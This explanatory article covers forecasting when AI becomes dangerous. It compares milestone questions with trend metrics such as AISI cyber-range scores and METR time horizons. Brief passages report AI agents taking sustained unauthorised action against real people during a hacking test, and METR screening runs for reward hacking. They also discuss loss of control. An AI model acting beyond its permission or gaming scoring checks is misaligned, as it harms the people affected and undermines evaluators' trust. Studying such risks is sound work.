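# Milestone Questions and Trend Metrics for Tracking Progress Toward Dangerous AI

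## What are milestone questions and trend metrics?

Milestone questions and trend metrics are the two main kinds of indicator people use to forecast when AI systems will become dangerous. A milestone question is a forecasting question about whether or when a defined event will happen. A trend metric is a quantity, such as a test score, that people measure repeatedly and then extrapolate. Both can track the same ability, as they did with hacking in 2026.

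The RAND Forecasting Initiative's milestone question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on an online forecasting platform on 19 December 2025. Forecasters estimated the probability that, before 1 July 2026, hackers with ties to a state would use AI in an attack that disrupted power, water, hospitals or other critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The pooled forecast of the 67 participants was 4% when the question closed, and the answer was No.

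In April 2026, while that question was still open, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a score for much the same ability in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its researchers had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The researchers plotted the average number of steps each AI model completed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the previous top scorer, averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview overtook it with an average of 22 and completed the attack in three of its ten attempts.

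Someone who followed only the question saw a low probability and then a No, while someone who followed only the score saw a model complete, for the first time, an attack that would take a human days. These results are consistent because a Yes required a state willing to attack a power grid, a weak target and somebody to trace the culprit, whereas the score measures only what a model can do in a laboratory.

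### Dangerous abilities and the value of warning

For these forecasts, AI counts as dangerous if it can automate AI research, carry out serious cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons, or escape human control.

The danger in automated AI research is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each advance in AI also speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years. The other three abilities might then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. There is already concrete evidence on cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Such findings can help defenders patch the flaws or attackers exploit them.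 Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Escape from human control is the hardest of the four to picture. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. Later that year, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test of hacking skills. This fell well short of permanent escape, but the Singapore Consensus treats behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of it.

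Early warning matters because evidence about risk arrives more slowly than the abilities do. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The time available can be short. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Nobody can recall open weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. So when a hacking ability first appears in a restricted model, defenders may have about half a year to fix the software it can break. A good forecast made before the ability appears gives them more time.

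### The vocabulary of forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Most trend metrics start from one or more benchmarks.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. For its question on cyberattacks, the RAND Forecasting Initiative set three conditions. Credible reports had to describe a substantial use of AI; a government, a major security firm or a similar body had to link the attackers to a state; and the attack had to disrupt infrastructure measurably, such as by causing a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. Spying alone did not count, nor did attacks on countries outside the question's list of 19, such as Poland and Spain. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two people who read the same text differently are in effect forecasting different events,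 and one of them will get a poor score even if their reasoning was sound. Metaculus questions ask for a yes or no, a date, or a number.

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The crowd's 4% forecast was its last before the question closed, so its lead time was close to zero. Someone who answered on the opening day had a lead time of just over six months, which made forecasting much harder.

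A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Laplace's rule of succession turns this record into a probability. If an event has happened in *s* out of *n* past periods, its probability in the next period is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An event that has not occurred in the last ten half-years gets 1/12, or about 8%. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an analysis that used this rule as the baseline for Metaculus forecasters to beat. The rule is a weak guide to unprecedented events because the probability it gives them depends on how far back one starts counting.

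Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance should happen. In a worked example by the forecasting specialist Stephan Kolassa, 9 of the 12 events given a 75% chance happened, which matches the forecast exactly, but so did 2 of the 8 events given a 0% chance. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration. A forecaster who quotes the base rate every time can also be well calibrated but of little use.

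### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. For the crowd's last forecast on cyberattacks:

(0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

If such an attack had taken place, the same forecast would have scored (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 on each by always answering 50%, so an average above 0.25 across many questions is worse than what a person could get with no knowledge.

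Squaring the error makes the Brier score "proper", which is statisticians' term for a rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. A simpler rule would award forecasters the probability they had put on the actual outcome, but a dice example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that this rewards exaggeration. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecast averages 0.139 and the exaggerated one 0.153.

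Forecasts of a number or a date are scored differently, because hardly anyone will name the exact value. The forecaster draws a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over all possible values, and the score depends on where the outcome falls on that curve. For example, Metaculus asked what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI builds by statistically linking many benchmarks, would be by 30 April 2026. The crowd's central estimate was 164 and the result was 159. How good that forecast was depends on the width of the curve. A forecaster who had put nearly all the probability between 163 and 165 would score badly, while one whose curve had the same centre but spread from 155 to 173 would do much better. Some scoring rules use only the height of the curve at the outcome. Others, as Metaculus notes, use the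 whole distribution and so reward a forecast for landing near the outcome.

### Turning one format into the other

Setting a threshold on a metric creates a milestone. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) turns RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, into a question about a date, with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours for the AI. In August 2025, with only 13 people having answered, the median forecast was 31 March 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to October 2027. The conversion is easy but discards information, since scores of 0.5 and 1.49 both leave the question open.

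A series of milestones can also serve as a coarse trend. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later a model finished The Last Ones. By May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, a newer version of the same model had also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before. These three events show a clear direction but have no common unit, so nobody can say whether the jump from expert tasks to a whole network was larger than the jump from The Last Ones to Cooling Tower. A percentage gives a finer trend. AISI found that the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025.

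A single chart can show both formats. AISI plotted the steps completed in The Last Ones and drew horizontal lines to mark milestones in the attack.

### The question and the method of answering it

People often answer milestone questions by judgement and forecast trend metrics by drawing a line through the data, but the format of a question does not determine the method.

A milestone forecast can come from extrapolating a trend, and a score forecast can come from gut feeling. The research non-profit METR estimates how long a software task AI can complete, and this length has doubled every seven months. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, extends that trend to a milestone of AI completing tasks that last several days by 2030. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) asks for a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark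 of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The best score was 38.3% when the question opened in February. Some participants will have fitted a curve to past scores and others will have guessed, and the platform treats both kinds of forecast equally.

A third method is to reason from first principles about how hard a task is. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this is often more reliable than extrapolation for tasks that AI cannot do at all, while extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that it can already do at some minimal level. Erdil's best evidence is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what the systems of the day could do. Programming, mathematics and image generation are missing from it. These abilities did not yet exist, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

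Reasoning from first principles also has a weakness, as Erdil's calculation for human-level AI shows. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations, and AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil spreads the uncertainty evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, assumes that total computation will grow a thousandfold by 2030, and estimates a chance of about 20% that developers will find a good enough algorithm by then. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives 10%, which Erdil considers too low because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. These estimates depend almost entirely on the even spread, and no data support that choice over another.

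The distinction matters when comparing track records. If a crowd misjudges the date of a milestone, its reasoning may be at fault, and the same people might have misjudged a benchmark score just as badly.

### Three tests for an indicator

An indicator of dangerous AI, whatever its format, must be resolvable, stay informative, and be relevant to danger. The two indicators of hacking ability don't meet these criteria equally well.

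Both could be settled. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved its question on the day it closed, though a real attack that used a little AI might have led to a long dispute over the meaning of "substantial". Counting steps in a simulation is simpler, as long as the test conditions stay the same. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that they got further when they could use more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A result such as "22 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power the model was allowed to use.

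An indicator stays informative as long as new results could change someone's mind. Between January and July 2026, the answer to the milestone question remained no, while the score changed several times. But scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum. By May, AISI reported, the newest models had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its separate suite of shorter hacking problems, which left little room to measure further progress.

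The ranking reverses when the two are compared on relevance to danger. The milestone question concerned actual harm to infrastructure, so it was clearly relevant, but a Yes would have come too late to serve as a warning. The score came early enough, but The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Better forecasting would not close that gap, because even an exact prediction of next year's step count would not show how a model would perform against defended networks. Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report* that even if benchmark scores were easy to predict, their real-world impact would remain highly uncertain. AI companies face the same difficulty when they choose capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their safety policies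 call for added safeguards.

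## Why are milestone questions so hard to resolve?

The resolution criteria of a milestone question may have to work for years while AI changes. The best-known case is on Metaculus, where Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which somebody would publicly announce a single AI system able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
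- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense;
- match the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

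The system also has to be unified. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. Anthony added this clause to rule out a set of specialised programs packaged as one.

The question was still unresolved in June 2026, more than six years after it opened. It is hard to say how many of its conditions AI has met, even though they all look concrete.

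### Checking the four conditions

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize worked this way for most of its history, and nobody ever won the silver medal. According to the May 2023 forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the finals had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges.

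The last contest in this format took place in September 2018. A year later, members of the public chatted with programs they knew were programs, and the prize then lapsed. Anthony's question opened 16 months after the last event at which a program could have met the question's first condition. Metaculus' administrators later ruled that a similar test would count if reasonably well-informed judges tried to identify the machine.

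That ruling excludes most of the passes that have made headlines. In one experiment, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Commenters on *AGI When?*, a play-money market on Manifold, pointed out that those conversations lasted five minutes, while the market requires at least two hours. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in June that two models had convinced people they were human. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) explains that people still dispute whether language models have passed. Anthony's condition calls for longer and tougher questioning, and nobody has had the job of organising it regularly since the Loebner Prize ended.

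Chance is another problem, because even a perfect imitation of a human would sometimes lose, as the forum post notes. If each of the four judges can only guess, the program has an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two of them, so it would fail nearly a third of the time. Anthony's condition includes the word "reliably" but no pass rate.

The Winograd condition is the easiest to check. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to see that "it" means the trophy. Collections of these sentences are public, so anyone can run the test, although a model may have seen the answers in training. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, concluded in February 2026 that only the Atari game condition remained unmet. The site credits models as old as GPT-3 with meeting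 some of the conditions. Mollick's tally was an informal social media post that focused more on models' abilities than on the question's exact wording.

The detailed conditions matter most for the SAT. Current models can do the mathematics easily, but they are trained on much of the public web, which includes many old SAT papers. A model with a perfect score has probably exceeded the ten-paper limit, but outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish a list of their training data. To be sure of complying, a developer would have to train a large model from scratch with the papers filtered out, which nobody has a commercial reason to do.

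The condition people most often cite as unmet is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as seemingly settled in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared, with only the Atari condition keeping it open. The post reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours when tested on video games.

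Lack of interest may be as big an obstacle as difficulty. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), forecasters predicted the record score on Montezuma's Revenge, as of February 2023, for programs with no built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, but the result was 43,791. The forecasting scale started at about 43,800, which suggests that the record had not changed in two years. Researchers had probably turned to other problems.

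The unified-system clause, which requires one system to do everything, has a loophole. A developer could satisfy it by fine-tuning a single language model on Winograd sentences, SAT problems and the Atari game, but the model might be no better at other tasks than before, and perhaps worse.

### The stricter version

In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, with the middle half of the probability between November 2026 and March 2032. About 1,700 people had answered. A second Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a higher bar. Its median was February 2033, with the middle half between March 2029 and June 2041.

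The second question, reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, avoids some of the first one's mistakes. It doesn't depend on a prize. Its Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The system also needs general robotic abilities, which a chatbot does not have. A single successful demonstration is enough, though the text still includes the word "reliably". Metaculus' administrators decide whether the test was well designed, which makes the question less likely to become obsolete, but forecasters must now guess what the administrators will accept.

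### How other questions have failed

Vague terms can deter people from betting before anything has happened. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve Yes if "industry experts" agreed that AI had reached that level. One trader wanted to bet but refused these terms because they considered industry experts biased.

A clearly worded forecast can still fail to cover what happens. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and Cotra thought the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous (Cotra, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). Refereeing usually takes months, so AI could produce a proof good enough for a top journal long before the paper is published there.

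The tests that milestone questions rely on can also disappear. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened when the prize was already defunct. Five people answered, with a median forecast of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. A question about persuasion risk in a survey on AI progress likewise had to be voided.

In other cases the test is possible but nobody runs it. Outside AI, Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) needed somebody to run such a test by April 2023. Metaculus annulled the question after 162 people had put the chance of a pass at 55%, presumably because there had been no suitable test. This is less likely to happen with bets on AI winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, since the organisers set new problems every year and AI companies are keen to try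 them.

A system can also meet a question's criteria without being what the question's author had in mind. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market on whether this will happen to the general AI question. After Metaculus resolves that question, the market's creator will decide whether the system that met the criteria deserves to be called "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Traders put the chance that it won't at 76%. Too few people have traded for the number to mean much, but the worry is reasonable for any list of tests that a developer could train for one by one.

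Finally, the person who settles the question may have a stake in the answer. According to the copy on Manifold, the general AI question can be resolved by a "confident credible statement" from developers that their system can meet all the criteria. A company that is raising money or competing for customers has a clear reason to make such a statement. The word "credible" offers some protection, as long as someone independent judges credibility.

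### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and the non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules in full. They avoid many of the faults described above because they create a test specifically for the bet and require someone to run it.

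A committee of three oversees the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, take two of the seats and together choose a neutral third member. Both bettors thus have a say in how the test is run, but neither has a majority. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge then chats by text with the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the computer has to succeed in two ways:

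- at least two of the three judges must declare it human;
- when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

The second requirement guards against lenient judges. Even if they declare everyone human, the computer still has to seem as human as most of the foils.

Even these rules have gaps. A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own 24 hours of interviews, but the rules do not specify whether the computer must pass all of them or only one. They also define a human as a person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, with "the use of an external computer" given as an example. Read literally, this would bar nearly everyone with a smartphone from serving as a judge or foil. This definition alone might have made the bet unworkable if Kurzweil and Kapor could not agree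 to amend rules they find inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

According to a clarification on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the foundation counts. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poorly it performed and predicted a long period of dubious claims. The rules allow sessions before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls one must find the funding, and the foundation need not hold more than two.

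Forecasters disagree about the outcome. In September 2025 the crowd on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Two months later the page for Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a market on the same bet at 52%. Manifold traders may have been more sceptical about AI in general or had more doubts about how the committee would run the test, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

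### How often questions get annulled

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They wanted to know whether AI could write better ones. AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions based on news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Keeping only drafts with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

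An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 by hand and judged that 3 should be annulled. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data, and in the other two the source named in the criteria did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate the annulment rate with the same formula as Laplace's rule of succession:

(3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

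The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it just includes the Metaculus figure of 8%, whose source the main text of the paper does not explain. The machine-written questions may be better, but a sample of 100 is too small to show it. The comparison is also uneven, because the machine-written questions ran for three months at most and dealt mainly with policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases. Metaculus has questions that stay open for decades, which gives tests and data sources much more time to disappear. Bosse and colleagues also asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the machine-written questions, and the forecasters rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

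The same study shows that a low annulment rate can mislead, because a careless resolver fails to catch badly written questions. AI agents also resolved all 1,499 questions and annulled only 5, or 0.3%. In the hand-checked sample, they missed two of the three questions that deserved annulment. Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro voted first, and on their own they would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which broke ties.

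These rates cover questions on all subjects. For AI, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not yet due, since some questions ran for more than six years.

### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to appoint people to decide. Metaculus can designate a person or group, which it calls a "resolution council", to settle or annul a question. For the general AI question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote if nobody demonstrates a qualifying system and no developer credibly claims to have one.

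Human judges can handle cases that the rules don't cover, but forecasters must then partly predict what the judges will think. The judges' independence is also hard to guarantee. Whoever wrote the general AI question chooses both experts, so the committee is likely to share that person's view of what counts as general AI. Judges must also be alive and willing to serve when the question resolves, possibly decades later, so the Long Now Foundation can replace absent members of the Kurzweil–Kapor committee.

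Some milestone questions take much longer to resolve than others. Bosse and colleagues found that a person with AI assistance needed 13 minutes on average to resolve one of their questions carefully. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules require at least 72 hours of interviews per session, plus the time to recruit the participants.

Another remedy is to repair the criteria while the question is open. *AGI When?* calls its rules a draft and reserves the right to change them to fit the spirit of the question. This keeps the question relevant, but anyone who bet before a change bet on different terms. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria", and rules that can change will not reassure people who feel this way. Tying a question to a published number leaves less to argue about, although publishers sometimes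 revise their numbers too.

A question writer can also ask about the same ability in several wordings, so that one bad definition does not spoil all the results. Metaculus has at least four questions about demanding Turing tests. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 11 April 2029 in September 2025 and an upper quartile of December 2033, so its forecasters put the chance of a pass before 2030 between 50% and 75%. At the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test, which also involves hours of questioning. Someone who saw only one of these forecasts would not know how much the result depends on the exact test or on who answered.

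The drawback is that forecasters are split among the wordings. The weakly general AI question had about 1,700 forecasters in June 2026. In September 2025 the Kurzweil–Kapor question had 524 and the long Turing test 174, and the Loebner medal question never got more than five. Every extra wording also adds to the work of resolving questions. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters, whose forecast stood at 60%, but in December 2024 it had closed and nobody had yet resolved it.

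AI may make it easier to forecast several wordings of the same question. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so a question writer could get a competent forecast for each of twenty definitions without recruiting a crowd, though someone would still have to determine which definitions had been met.

### Do forecasters read the fine print?

Careful resolution criteria help only if forecasters use them. Sceptics suspect that most people see "weakly general AI" in the question's title and give a date for whatever they think it means.

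There is some evidence for this. In October 2025 the page of Anthony's question listed factors that users thought would bring the date forward or push it back, including a war over Taiwan, export controls on chips, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and agents that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps in a row. None of the listed factors concerned the Loebner Prize or Montezuma's Revenge. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would meet every condition by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, which examined the Turing test condition closely, found this hard to imagine, and no system met the conditions in time.

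Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI" has moved in a way that the question's title alone cannot easily explain. The date first moved closer, with The Decoder, a news site, reporting medians of 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. It then moved back, from 11 December 2026 in December 2024 to 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. That is a slip of 18 months in 18 months, while AI was improving fast. Forecasters who had the everyday meaning of "weakly general AI" in mind had little reason to keep postponing it, unlike those waiting for a chatbot to explore 24 rooms of an old video game. At least one Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by 2025 explicitly because of the game and the unified-system clause.

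The general AI question helps test this explanation because its conditions do not include the game. Its median also moved later at first, from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October, so part of the shift probably came from a general loss of confidence in rapid progress. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the general AI median moved four months earlier, while the weakly general one moved another eight months later. These movements are small and the numbers are noisy, but they fit what we would expect if many forecasters had read the conditions.

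Some forecasters are probably predicting when AI will be broadly capable, while others are predicting when somebody will run four particular tests, and the median combines both. The gap between these two dates grows as AI advances without anyone running the tests. The median of June 2028 is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be broadly capable, since it depends partly on when a developer will choose to test a system on Montezuma's Revenge.

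## How is a time horizon measured?

Trend metrics avoid the disputes over wording that affect milestone questions, but their values depend on choices that are easy to miss in a chart. The best-known trend metric for AI agents is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time humans take to complete tasks at which METR predicts an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

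METR wanted to put very different AI models on one scale. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so anyone comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 had to compare scores from different tests. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says the project began as a search for a vertical axis. The time a task takes a human can serve as that axis because it applies to both three-second questions and day-long projects.

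### Timing the humans

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven were eight-hour research projects from RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster.

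METR then hired people to do the tasks and timed them. Most were professionals with about five years' experience, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

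Ignoring failed attempts probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time drop out of the average. Kwa and colleagues accepted this bias because many failures had causes that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom and a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. Failures were so common that when the researchers applied their method to the humans, the humans' 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task.

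### Running the AI

Each AI model attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, so partial progress counts as a failure.

METR also checks for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. Staff also check that the model had a large enough text budget. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

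### Fitting the curve

AI models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when success is plotted against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the human completion time. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon:

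80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so that a large family does not dominate the fit.

No theory of how AI works implies this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls it a convenient form. A different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

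### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, serves here only to illustrate the arithmetic, since newer models have left it far behind. METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes from the same evaluation. These two numbers determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

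With the slope, one can predict GPT-5's success on a task of any length. For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + (480/137)^0.815) = 1 / (1 + 2.78) ≈ 26%

The same curve predicts a success rate of about 66% on a one-hour task and 17% on a 16-hour one. GPT-5 therefore had no sharp limit at 2 hours 17 minutes. It failed many shorter tasks and, according to the curve, would complete some that take a person two working days. The prediction for eight-hour tasks is less certain than the calculation suggests, because only 14 of the tasks then in use were that long.

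A 50% success rate for tasks of a given length is an average, and the model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How one part of the curve pulls on another

Since the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on very short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 whose 50% time horizon was 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though the change made the model's record strictly better.

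A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. AI models occasionally fail at these, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses the 80% line at shorter tasks and, for a strong model, the 50% line at longer ones. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The two horizons are therefore not independent, and a change in one can be a side effect of a change in the other.

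Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR has little confidence in the exact size of the reduction.

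### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line through the models that were the best available at release. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025 the line ran from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of a few seconds at most, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

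The doubling time is better established than any single horizon. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, will not change.

The slope also matters more for forecasting than any one model's exact horizon. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours, or about a month of human work. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach that horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. Allowing for uncertainty in the past trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

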